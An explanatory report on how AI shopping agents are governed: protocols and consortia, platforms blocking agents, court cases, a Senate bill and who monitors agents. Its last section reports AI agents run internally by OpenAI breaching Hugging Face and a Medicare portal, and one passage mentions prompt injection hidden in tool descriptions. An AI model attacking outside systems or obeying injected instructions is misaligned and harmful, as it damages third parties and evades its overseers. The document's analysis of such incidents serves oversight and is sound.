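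If lawmakers applied these rights only to cards, developers could avoid the cost by steering agents towards stablecoins. Applying them to every payment method would be fairer to users, but a stablecoin transfer may have no bank or card issuer to pay the refund. The most practical party to hold responsible would then be the company that supplied the agent or its wallet.

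## Who controls the protocols for communication

An agent can buy from a shop only if it can read the shop's offer and the shop's software can read the agent's payment mandate. The two best-known protocols for such messages started at AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to one another. Since August 2026, a single industry consortium has hosted both protocols.

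### A fare search and a changed booking

An airline that wants agents to search its fares can run an MCP server, a program that offers some of the airline's functions as "tools". The agent asks for a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The agent's model reads the descriptions and picks a tool. A simplified request for a fare search looks like this:

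```
{"id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_fares",
            "arguments": {"to": "Lisbon", "max_price": 450}}}
```

The server sends its answer under the same number:

```
{"id": 7, "result": {"content":
  [{"type": "text", "text": "Flight 212, return, $400"}]}}
```

The server can be ordinary software with no AI in it. A2A suits jobs that take longer or need some discussion. Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to reach it. Suppose the traveller wants to fly on Friday instead. The traveller's agent asks the airline's agent to move the booking. The airline's agent opens task 81, sets its status to "input required" and asks whether the traveller will pay a $60 fee. The traveller's agent agrees under the same task number, and the airline's agent changes the ticket and marks the task completed. Neither agent sees the other's instructions, memory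 or tools.

*AI Protocols* (2025), an early draft that engineers submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, explains that developers usually tune an agent for a particular task, so an agent that receives a request outside its speciality has to call on another. The MCP and A2A protocols overlap, since an airline can put an agent behind an MCP tool. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that a shopping protocol from Google and Shopify can run over either one, so a change to MCP or A2A can affect shops that have never dealt with Anthropic or Google.

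### From company projects to a consortium

On 9 December 2025, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). Anthropic contributed MCP to it. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed goose, a program for running agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), developers had already published more than 10,000 MCP servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported the protocol. Anthropic's competitors had therefore adopted MCP before they had any formal role in running it.

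A2A took longer to reach the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM merged a competing protocol into it later that summer. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reports A2A's move from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio into the AAIF, which by then had more than 250 members. Axios says the AAIF started with fewer than 40, but the founding announcement names 49. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced another 97 in February.

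| Membership level | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 8 | 8 |
| Gold | 18 | 36 |
| Silver | 23 | 102 |
| Total | 49 | 146 |

The platinum members of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members pay dues according to their level. Linux Foundation projects usually give each top-level member a seat on the governing board and let the lower levels elect a few directors, so the 102 silver members may have less say over the budget than the eight platinum members. David Nalley, a director at AWS, became chair of the AAIF's board in February.

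The board decides how to spend the money and which new projects to admit, but each project's maintainers, the engineers who approve changes, control its technical direction. When Anthropic gave MCP away, the project's rules let its two lead maintainers, who had created MCP at Anthropic, veto any change. Anthropic said that the transfer would not change the project's governance. The other members could therefore outvote Anthropic on the budget, but control of the protocol was not really shared because they could not change it over the lead maintainers' objection. A2A was closer to shared control when it joined the Linux Foundation, because its technical committee had representatives from eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, AWS and Salesforce.

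### Owning a protocol and getting people to use it

Owning the text and code of MCP gives the Linux Foundation little power, since the licence lets anyone copy and change them. A trademark on the name gives its holder more power, because the holder can stop competitors from using the name for an incompatible product. But neither determines what people use. For example, if MCP's maintainers required every shopping tool to give its refund terms in a standard field and the most popular assistant ignored that field, few shops would fill it in.

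The Personal Agent Protocol, known as Poppy, shows how much deployment matters. Meta and Sierra, which sells customer service agents to businesses, announced it on 6 October with partners including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart (Dina, 2026, *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*). The protocol's site presents it as a middle option between blocking customers' agents and letting them log in with the customer's full rights.

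Under Poppy, a business publishes a file at a fixed address on its website. The file lists the sign-in method, the permissions an agent can request, and whether the business offers web pages, APIs, MCP tools or an agent of its own. An airline could let any agent search for flights, show bookings only after the traveller signs in, and require the traveller's approval for purchases. The traveller signs in on the airline's own page and can grant less than the airline allows, such as permission to see a booking but not change it.

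*Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (Lane, 2026) counts four drafts of the Poppy protocol in a month. According to *Bret Taylor*, Sierra's list of posts by its co-founder, version 1.0 was released on 13 November, when the protocol was already on for every user of Meta's agent, Muse, and every merchant on Shopify. The merchants did not have to do anything. Meta and Shopify gave Poppy large numbers of agents and shops at once, so it avoided the slow start of most new protocols.

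The rollout of Poppy was incomplete. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, describes a check on 17 November of three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury. All four still published files in version 0.4, which an agent built only for version 1.0 cannot use. Sierra also named the lender Synchrony among the companies putting Poppy into use, although its own post described Synchrony as still exploring the idea. Mercury had gone further by letting customers have an agent check balances and request transfers, which Mercury sends only after the account's usual approvals. Signed approvals and payments tied to them were still listed as future work for Poppy.

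Anyone can use Poppy under an open licence, so Meta and Sierra cannot charge for it. In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026) argues that the money in an open standard usually goes to whoever controls the parts around it. For Poppy, these are the service that finds businesses, the default permissions and the record of each session. Most customers accept the defaults, so whoever sets them largely decides what agents may do. A company that sees sessions at many businesses also learns about demand that no single business can see. Meta already has an advertising business that could use this information, though Neely offers no evidence that it does.

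### Rivals that mostly do different jobs

In July 2026, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, Snowflake, ServiceNow and others backed a new standard, Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD). Tauschek and Wong (2026), in *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup*, cite a report in The Information that presented it as an attempt to beat back Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which was among the first supporters. MCP was well established by then, with about 97 million downloads a month of the software kits that developers use to build on it. (Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the number of developers is far smaller.)

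ARD helps agents find tools and services, and MCP lets them use the tools they find. Tauschek and Wong report that ARD's backers position it alongside MCP, and that Microsoft made MCP agents available in Word, Excel and Outlook the same week. ARD could still give its backers a lot of power. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, points out that control over how agents find services can influence which services they find. An airline with a perfect MCP server would lose sales if the main directories ranked it last.

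| Effort | Who leads it | What it does | Nearest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Resource Discovery, July 2026 | Authors from Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face | Finds tools and services | AGNTCY, a project that Cisco started |
| Personal Agent Protocol, October 2026 | Sierra and Meta | Signs users in and limits what their agents may do | PACT |
| PACT, October 2026 | Decagon, a competitor of Sierra | Records what a customer has allowed | Personal Agent Protocol |

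PACT is the clearest case of duplication. Decagon launched it the same day Poppy launched, to solve the same problem, according to poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), an unofficial guide that predicts some of these protocols will merge or fade. Branscombe lists several more protocols, including three unrelated ones abbreviated ACP. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, described the situation to Branscombe as a "land grab".

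Having several protocols for the same job does much less harm if every company supports all of them than if each picks only one. If 50 agent developers and 200 airlines all had to implement three such protocols, they would write 750 implementations, three times as many as with one protocol but far fewer than the 10,000 separate connections they would need with none. If the companies on both sides were instead divided equally among three incompatible protocols, only a third of the 10,000 possible pairs could do business.

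So far the large companies have mostly chosen to support several protocols. Stripe and Shopify had joined Visa's protocol for recognising agents before they backed Poppy, and by November the logos of Visa and OpenAI were among those of Poppy's more than 100 partners. Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, Snowflake and ServiceNow belong to the AAIF and also back ARD. Some competitors have also pooled their work. Goodtech's *Agentic AI Foundation* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba donated further agent tools to the AAIF to avoid fragmentation, and PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) described similar cooperation in late November.

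Competition among these groups has therefore produced many protocols quickly, while companies that belong to several groups have kept the protocols from splitting the market. This may not last, since the companies have not yet had much money at stake, and the evidence covers only five months. Small businesses also benefit little. Google can afford engineers for every protocol, but a small hotel will probably support whichever protocols its booking software includes, so its software supplier will make the choice.

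### Arguments for and against consortium control

A consortium's main advantage is that competitors can build on its protocols without depending on a rival. If Anthropic alone controlled MCP, Microsoft would have to worry that a future version might suit Claude better than Copilot. A consortium also costs taxpayers little, and its members' engineers can test a draft on real products before they approve it. A government agency would have to hire those engineers or wait for them to comment.

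#### The largest members

Large companies can dominate a consortium without breaking any rules, because they pay the highest dues and run the assistants that would have to adopt a protocol. Smaller members have little reason to approve a change that the largest ones will not implement.

Defenders of consortia reply that open licences limit this power, because unhappy members can take the code and leave. In March 2024, the company behind Redis, a widely used database, adopted a more restrictive licence. Just over a week later, AWS, Google, Oracle and others started a free alternative, Valkey, from the old code, under the Linux Foundation. This worked because those companies had their own engineers and customers. A group of small travel agencies could legally copy MCP, but they could not make ChatGPT use their version. Leaving a protocol is also harder than leaving a database, since two companies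 can run different databases and still trade with each other.

#### Users and governments

None of the 146 members named by February 2026 was a government agency or a consumer organisation. The closest was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, which joined at the silver level. MCP's maintainers discuss proposals in public and anyone can comment, but a traveller who loses $400 because of a badly designed default is unlikely to have followed a technical debate about it months earlier.

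Governments could pay for a group to represent consumers in the committees that set protocols for agents. The European Union already funds ANEC, an association that represents consumers in standards committees for products such as toys and household appliances. A similar group for agents could propose, for example, that an agent always show the price before it buys. The group would still need votes or public pressure to get such a rule adopted, and companies could ignore the rule even then.

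#### Slow security fixes

MCP's first version gave remote servers no standard way to check who was calling. Anthropic, which still controlled the protocol alone, added one four months later, in March 2025. A consortium could take longer to fix a comparable flaw, since more companies would have to agree that it was a flaw. A malicious server can also hide a prompt injection in a tool's description, which the agent's model reads, and this weakness is hard to remove by any procedure.

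Agreeing on a fix often takes less time than getting it installed. If 95 per cent of 10,000 servers installed an update within a month, 500 would remain exposed, whoever had written it. A platform such as Shopify can update all of its merchants at once, but its out-of-date Poppy files show that it does not always do so promptly. The companies behind the largest assistants could force the remaining operators to update by refusing to connect to outdated servers, much as browser makers stopped trusting careless certificate authorities. That would make users safer, but it would also give those companies more control over who can reach users.

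#### Antitrust law

Antitrust authorities watch standards groups because these groups bring competitors together to make decisions that can exclude other companies. In the late 1970s, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, learned that a fire safety association might approve a plastic alternative. They recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where members rejected the plastic pipe by 394 votes to 390. A plastic manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel companies could be liable even though they had followed the association's rules.

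Agent companies could approve a security requirement that only their own products meet. Fair procedures reduce this risk. A 2004 US law limits the damages standards bodies can face if they notify the government of their work, but it doesn't protect their members. Fear of lawsuits may therefore keep companies from useful cooperation, such as agreeing to cut off a dangerous agent together. Overlapping loyalties are also a concern. Bret Taylor, for instance, runs Sierra, which co-leads Poppy, and serves on the board of OpenAI.

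### Governments as conveners

In February 2026, NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative supports industry-led standards and promotes American influence in international standards bodies. It also encourages open-source protocols and funds research on agents' security and identity, including an identity project that began with a concept paper the same month. NIST does not own any of the protocols and cannot make companies adopt them.

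NIST has coordinated standards before, for the "smart grid", in which electricity meters, power plants and appliances exchange data. A 2007 law gave it the job. In 2009 it set up a panel of companies, utilities and state regulators, and in 2010 it identified five groups of standards. The federal energy regulator could have written these into its rules but declined in 2011 because it found too little agreement among the companies that would have to use them. Many utilities still used the standards voluntarily. Unlike the AAIF, the smart grid panel included regulators, and NIST could bring regulators and consumer groups into discussions of agents in the same way.

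Federal agencies could add some pressure by buying only agents that support an open protocol. They would have to pick one likely to last, which would have been difficult in October 2026, when Poppy and PACT appeared on the same day.

China's government has stronger powers. Its standards administration can issue compulsory national standards as well as recommended ones, so it could order companies to connect their agents through a particular protocol. That would end a dispute between rival groups at once, but such orders can fail, as one for wireless networks did. In 2003 China required wireless equipment to use a national security standard called WAPI. Foreign manufacturers could get its secret encryption method only by working with one of about two dozen Chinese companies. The government postponed the requirement indefinitely in 2004 after protests from the United States, and most of the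 world continued to use the security built into Wi-Fi.

Chinese companies are taking part in the AAIF without waiting for a national protocol. Huawei joined as a gold member in February 2026, and Alibaba was among the companies that later donated tools. Their participation gives the consortium a reach that neither the US nor the Chinese government could easily achieve alone, but that participation depends on both governments' consent. After the United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, some American engineers stopped working with the company in standards groups because they were unsure what the law allowed. The Commerce Department had to issue a rule in 2020 to let them return.

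## Who may turn an agent away

A common protocol lets an agent talk to a shop, but the shop or the company that carries its web traffic can still refuse to deal with the agent. Neutrality and interoperability are two tests for judging such refusals.

Infrastructure is neutral if it serves all agents, including the operator's own, on equal terms regardless of who made them. If two agents behave identically but one gets slower access or pays higher fees because of who made it, the infrastructure is not neutral. A neutral operator can turn away an agent for its conduct, such as sending a thousand requests a second, as long as it would turn away any other agent for the same conduct.

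Systems are interoperable if they work together even though different organisations run them, so that users can switch between them. For agents, this means a user could replace one agent with a competitor's and still complete the same tasks at the same shops. Under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest technology platforms, systems must work together "in all the ways in which they are intended to function" (quoted in Goodman). An agent that can search a shop but cannot buy anything there would not meet this standard.

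A shop can pass one test and fail the other.

| The shop's policy | Neutral? | Interoperable? |
|---|---|---|
| Block every agent, and offer none of its own | Yes | No |
| Admit only its own agent | No | No |
| Admit three partners' agents on special terms | No | Only with those three |
| Admit any agent that meets a published standard | Yes, if the standard is fair | Yes |

### Security and self-interest

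On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's agent, from its shop. Customers who sent Muse there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the shop from Muse, and Meta had declined.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon says that Meta's agent Muse does not identify itself while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and scrapes data from their accounts. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use stored passwords and payment details without seeing them.

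Concern about how agents handle private data is reasonable. Chen (2026) reports in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* that the AI company Perplexity faced a class action in November 2026 over whether a setting that controls access to browsing history in its Comet browser works properly. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

But Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising if software did the shopping, because targeted advertising depends on people seeing it. Amazon also has a competing assistant, which it put in its shop's search bar by default in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*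 (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

A hypothetical shop shows how a security concern can hide a larger commercial one. The shop earns $4 on the goods in each order and $6 from the advertisements the customer sees on the way. Orders through an outside agent bring no advertising income and cost an extra 50 cents in fraud, which leaves $3.50. Suppose 100 customers start using the agent. The shop would need 15 extra sales through the agent to cover the fraud losses, but 186 to replace the lost advertising income as well. It could truthfully cite fraud when it blocked the agent, even though fraud alone would not have led it to do so.

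Outsiders rarely have these figures, but they can check whether a competitor could fix what the platform objects to. Meta could make Muse identify itself, and it could have customers sign in on Amazon's own page so that Muse never handled their passwords. It could not easily meet the complaint about personalised pages, because one reason to use an independent agent is to compare products without the shop's recommendations. A refusal on that ground protects Amazon's business more than its customers' security.

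### How websites recognise agents

A website that wants to treat agents differently from people has to recognise them. Traditionally, software announces itself in a user-agent string, a line of text sent with each request, but any program can copy another's string. Web Bot Auth, a method that engineers are developing at the IETF, replaces this claim with a signature:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
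2. The agent adds three items to each request: the address of that key, a list of what the signature covers, and the signature itself.
3. The signature covers the name of the site the agent is visiting and an expiry time, so a thief cannot use a copy at another site or for long.
4. The website, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

The signature shows which company runs the agent, but not who the user is or what the user has allowed. Visa's protocol for recognising shopping agents builds on the same method.

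Most websites do not perform such checks themselves. Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites and filters out unwanted bots for them. In August 2025 it created a category called "signed agents" for agents that act on a user's instructions and sign their requests. Developers apply to have their agents included, and Cloudflare reviews the applications. Website owners who use Cloudflare can set a rule for signed agents as a group. ChatGPT's agent and Block's goose were among the first Cloudflare recognised.

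*The Web Does Not Need Gatekeepers*, an essay that circulated among developers that month, accused Cloudflare of building an allowlist for the open web. It accepted that agents should be able to prove who they are, but objected to making developers ask one company for permission. Cloudflare also sells tools for building agents, so it may be reviewing applications from developers who use a competitor's tools.

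Cloudflare replies that website owners decide whom to admit, and that it only gives them the tools. Anyone can use Web Bot Auth without Cloudflare, and other companies that filter traffic have adopted it. In October 2025, Cloudflare proposed a common format for lists of agents, so that any organisation could publish a list and each website could choose which lists to trust.

This answers the charge about the technology better than the charge about power, because many owners keep the default settings. Cloudflare relied on this in July 2025, when it began blocking AI crawlers, which collect pages for AI companies, by default on new customers' sites. If it did the same to agents it didn't recognise, every owner kept the setting, and a fifth of shops used Cloudflare, an agent comparing prices at ten randomly chosen shops would have an 89 per cent chance of being blocked by at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰).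 Competing lists would reduce this power only if owners had a reason to choose among them.

Signing also puts honest agents at a disadvantage, because a shop can block every agent that identifies itself but may miss one that imitates a human visitor. Developers will therefore hesitate to have their agents sign unless shops promise to admit those that do.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

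Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. Amazon met the loss requirement with the hours its employees had spent trying to block Comet.

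On 9 March 2026, a district court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon customers' accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The court followed an earlier case in which Facebook had ordered a company called Power Ventures to stop using its site. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* reports that users' consent was not enough in that case once Facebook had withdrawn its own. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, suspended the injunction about a week later.

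On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The court's reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. Its assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions such as what to click but never contact Amazon's servers.

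The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person or company. They held that the customer accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. EFF, the digital rights group, had made the same technical argument in a brief to the court. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for using an agent. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

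Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360 reports in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, leaving the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the district court. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that Comet works differently from how the judges understood it, the main reason for their decision would no longer hold.

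#### What customers gained

The ruling came at an early stage of one case and concerns one word in the hacking laws. It does not give customers a right to send an agent. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

Amazon can still block agents by technical means, as it did with Muse six weeks later. It can also forbid them in its terms of service, a power the judges expressly left alone. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for Perplexity's users. If they are the ones accessing the site, Amazon might sue them instead.

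Another case shows how much contract law can matter. In 2022, the data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles did not amount to hacking, but the district court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the dispute ended with a permanent injunction against hiQ and $500,000 in damages for LinkedIn.

The decision may also push developers towards a less transparent design. An agent that works through the customer's browser is harder for a shop to tell from the customer, yet it now has some protection from the hacking laws, at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. An agent that contacts the shop from its developer's own servers does not have the same protection, even if it signs every request.

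### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, wants Congress to give customers the right that the court did not give them. His office released a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* for comment on 29 June. He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. He was the only sponsor, and the bill went to the Senate's commerce committee, according to the U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

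Davis Wright Tremaine says the introduced bill builds on the June draft and has the same main parts: a right to use an agent, equal access, duties on agents, and registration with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The figures and procedures below come from the June draft.

#### Who is covered

The duty to admit agents applies to any product or service with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in at least one month of the past year. It covers shops, social media, personal finance, communications and AI services. The largest AI assistants could therefore have to admit other companies' agents. A regional airline or small hotel chain could still turn every agent away.

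The draft calls an eligible agent a "custodial user agent". The user must expressly authorise it, and the authority must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. This arrangement is close to a delegation. Someone who runs an agent at home for their own use counts as a provider and must also register, which is a lot to ask of a hobbyist.

#### Registration

Providers must register with the FTC before their agents use a platform's interface. The FTC may let them register by declaring that they comply, and it or a certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not make clear whether an agent can work in the meantime. The FTC can remove a provider that breaks the rules. Unlike Estonia's agent code, the register would list the companies behind agents, not the people who use them.

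The FTC can recognise independent bodies that set standards and certify agents. It presumes that a certified agent meets its duties unless someone shows otherwise. A certification body may not get most of its revenue from any one agent provider or large platform. But a body that got 20 per cent from each of five agent providers would qualify, even though all its revenue would come from companies it judged. American telephone carriers' supervision of one another shows why such dependence is a risk.

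#### Duties of loyalty

An agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or act against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It must act as carefully as a prudent person would. It may use personal data only to do its job, and never for advertising or profiling. It must keep real-time records of its actions and let the user see them. It needs specific permission to hand its authority to another company's agent.

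Users cannot sign these duties away, so a provider cannot avoid them through its terms of service. Under them, Meta could not use what Muse learned in a shop to choose advertisements. Goodman explains that a platform's own agent would owe the same loyalty, so Amazon would have to make Alexa act in the customer's interests instead of Amazon's.

#### Equal access

Platforms must offer agents an interface on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, though an agent gets no more access than its user has. Platforms can limit the number of requests and charge for heavy use, but any fee must be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. A platform that connects its own agent to its service must offer competitors an equivalent connection. It also breaks the law if it changes the interface to undermine their access.

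The interface would give agents a separate means of access. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control the user's browser, as Comet's assistant does. Perplexity could therefore gain a right to use the interface while Amazon continued to fight the assistant's access through the browser.

#### Refusals and appeals

A platform can turn away an agent whose provider has not registered, an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud, and an agent whose user has withdrawn consent. It can also set security and privacy standards that are reasonably necessary to address a threat, but it must file them with the FTC, which publishes them.

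If a platform refuses an agent under its standards, it must tell the provider why and send a report to the FTC. The provider then has 14 days, a provisional figure in the draft, to fix the problem, and the platform can keep the agent out during that time. The provider can appeal to the FTC, which may order access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported by the platform's own evidence. The clause sets no deadline for that decision, so a small developer could lose its customers while it waits.

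Under these rules, Amazon would have had to point to a published standard before it blocked Muse for security reasons. A rule against storing passwords would probably qualify, but one requiring agents to show Amazon's personalised recommendations probably wouldn't. The FTC would publish the reports of refusals, so outsiders could see whether a platform cited security only when it refused its competitors' agents.

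The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. Even at $10 a user, a platform that unlawfully excluded an agent with 2 million users would be fined $20 million. But the bill leaves open who pays when an authenticated agent makes a mistake, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A platform would have to admit agents without knowing whether it would have to pay for their errors.

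### Goodman's objections

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, supports the bill's aims but doubts that anyone can yet check whether agents meet its duties. If an agent buys a $400 flight when another cost $380, investigators can see the purchase in a log, but not whether the agent chose that flight to earn a commission, by mistake, or because it expected the user to prefer the earlier departure. Models' explanations of their own reasoning are not reliable enough to establish the reason. When several agents work together, investigators may be unable to tell which one caused a bad result.

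Users' interests are also hard to define. Shoppers care about price, quality, ethics and status, and these can conflict. An agent has to guess how a user would weigh them, and Goodman warns that an honest mistake may be hard to distinguish from favouring the agent's own company.

These problems affect some of the bill's duties more than others. Keeping a record of actions is already feasible, and investigators do not need to understand a model's reasoning to check whether a company used shopping data for advertising. They could also test loyalty statistically, for example by checking whether an agent that made 10,000 purchases chose its developer's partners far more often than price and quality could explain. They would not need to explain any single choice. Goodman herself does not think the missing technology is fatal, because Congress could pay for research on audits and push the industry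 to develop standards.

Goodman's other objection is that the bill, especially its registration requirement, may assume more independence than the FTC still has. A 1914 law allowed the President to remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without claiming any of these grounds. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

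The danger is considerable because all the large platforms could refuse a developer's agents on the day the FTC removed the developer from the register. A President could use the threat of removal against a company that had criticised the government, even if the FTC never carried it out. Courts could overturn an unjustified removal, but perhaps not before the company had lost its customers.

Congress could reduce this risk without giving up the register. It could make registration automatic for any provider that files the required declaration, and require the FTC to prove its case to a judge before removing a provider. The court requirement would also slow the removal of dangerous agents, so the FTC would need the power to issue emergency suspensions that expire within days unless a judge extends them.

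### Europe's experience with compulsory access

The Digital Markets Act has required some of the largest platforms to interoperate with competitors since March 2024. Goodman warns that the EU has struggled to enforce these duties against Meta and Apple.

Meta has to let other messaging services connect to WhatsApp if they ask. When the duty began, Meta published its terms, which required other services to match WhatsApp's encryption. Signal and Threema, two competitors known for privacy, declined to connect because they did not want to weaken their protections. Meta announced the first connections in November 2025, 20 months after the duty took effect, with two little-known apps, BirdyChat and Haiku.

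Apple has to give other companies' devices and apps access to the iPhone features that its own products use. In March 2025, the European Commission specified what Apple must do, for example let other makers' watches display iPhone notifications. Apple replied that this would expose private messages to companies with weaker protections, and challenged the decision in court. It also kept some new features out of Europe, including one that lets people control an iPhone from a Mac. As with Amazon and Muse, the security concern may be real, but Apple also has a commercial reason to restrict access, since its own watches compete with those of other makers.

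The law would not clearly help a European who wanted to send an agent to Amazon. The law's interoperability duties cover messaging services, operating systems and virtual assistants, not online shops. Another clause lets users authorise a third party to receive their data from a platform continuously and free of charge. An agent could use this clause to read a customer's past orders, but would not gain a right to place a new one. When the Commission investigated Meta in December 2025 for shutting other companies' AI chatbots out of WhatsApp, it used ordinary competition law.

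The bill in the US Senate explicitly covers purchases and sets shorter deadlines. Platforms would have to publish interface documentation within 120 days, and NIST would have 180 days to identify suitable protocols. Judging by the European record, large platforms would contest what counts as an equivalent connection for much longer than that. Demand is one reason to expect a better result for agents than for messaging. WhatsApp's best-known competitors did not want to connect to it, but Meta and Perplexity have tried to shop at Amazon without permission.

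## Who monitors agents and who can stop them

A shop that allows an agent onto its website can monitor the agent and remove it later, but the shop sees only what happens on that site. The agent's developer, groups of companies that pool information, and the state also monitor agents.

| Observer | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its agents' instructions, reasoning and actions, across all customers | Effects on outsiders, and copies that run on other people's computers |
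| Platform the agent visits | Everything the agent does on that platform | Who sent the agent, and what it does elsewhere |
| Group of companies | Patterns too faint for one company to notice | Whatever the members don't share |
| State | Whatever the law lets it demand | Whatever nobody has detected or recorded |

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor agents most closely. It can read an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting, and can stop every agent on its servers at once. It can do neither for copies of a model that other people have downloaded. It also sees only the agent's side of a transaction. If an agent books 1,000 travellers into a hotel that does not exist, the developer's logs may record 1,000 successful bookings.

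A platform has a strong reason to look for misbehaviour because it suffers the damage. The state can demand records from companies that would prefer to keep quiet, but outside its own networks it mostly relies on others to detect misbehaviour. Two incidents in 2026, both involving agents that OpenAI was running internally, tested how well developers and platforms detect problems.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
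|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Victim detects it | By 16 July | Never |
| OpenAI detects it | 19–20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of it | 16 July | 24 September |

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself. Its security system uses a language model to sort warning signals, and a combination of these signals exposed the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. The safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran a downloadable model on its own computers instead.

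Hugging Face could see what the agents had done but not whose they were. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed the attack only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it.

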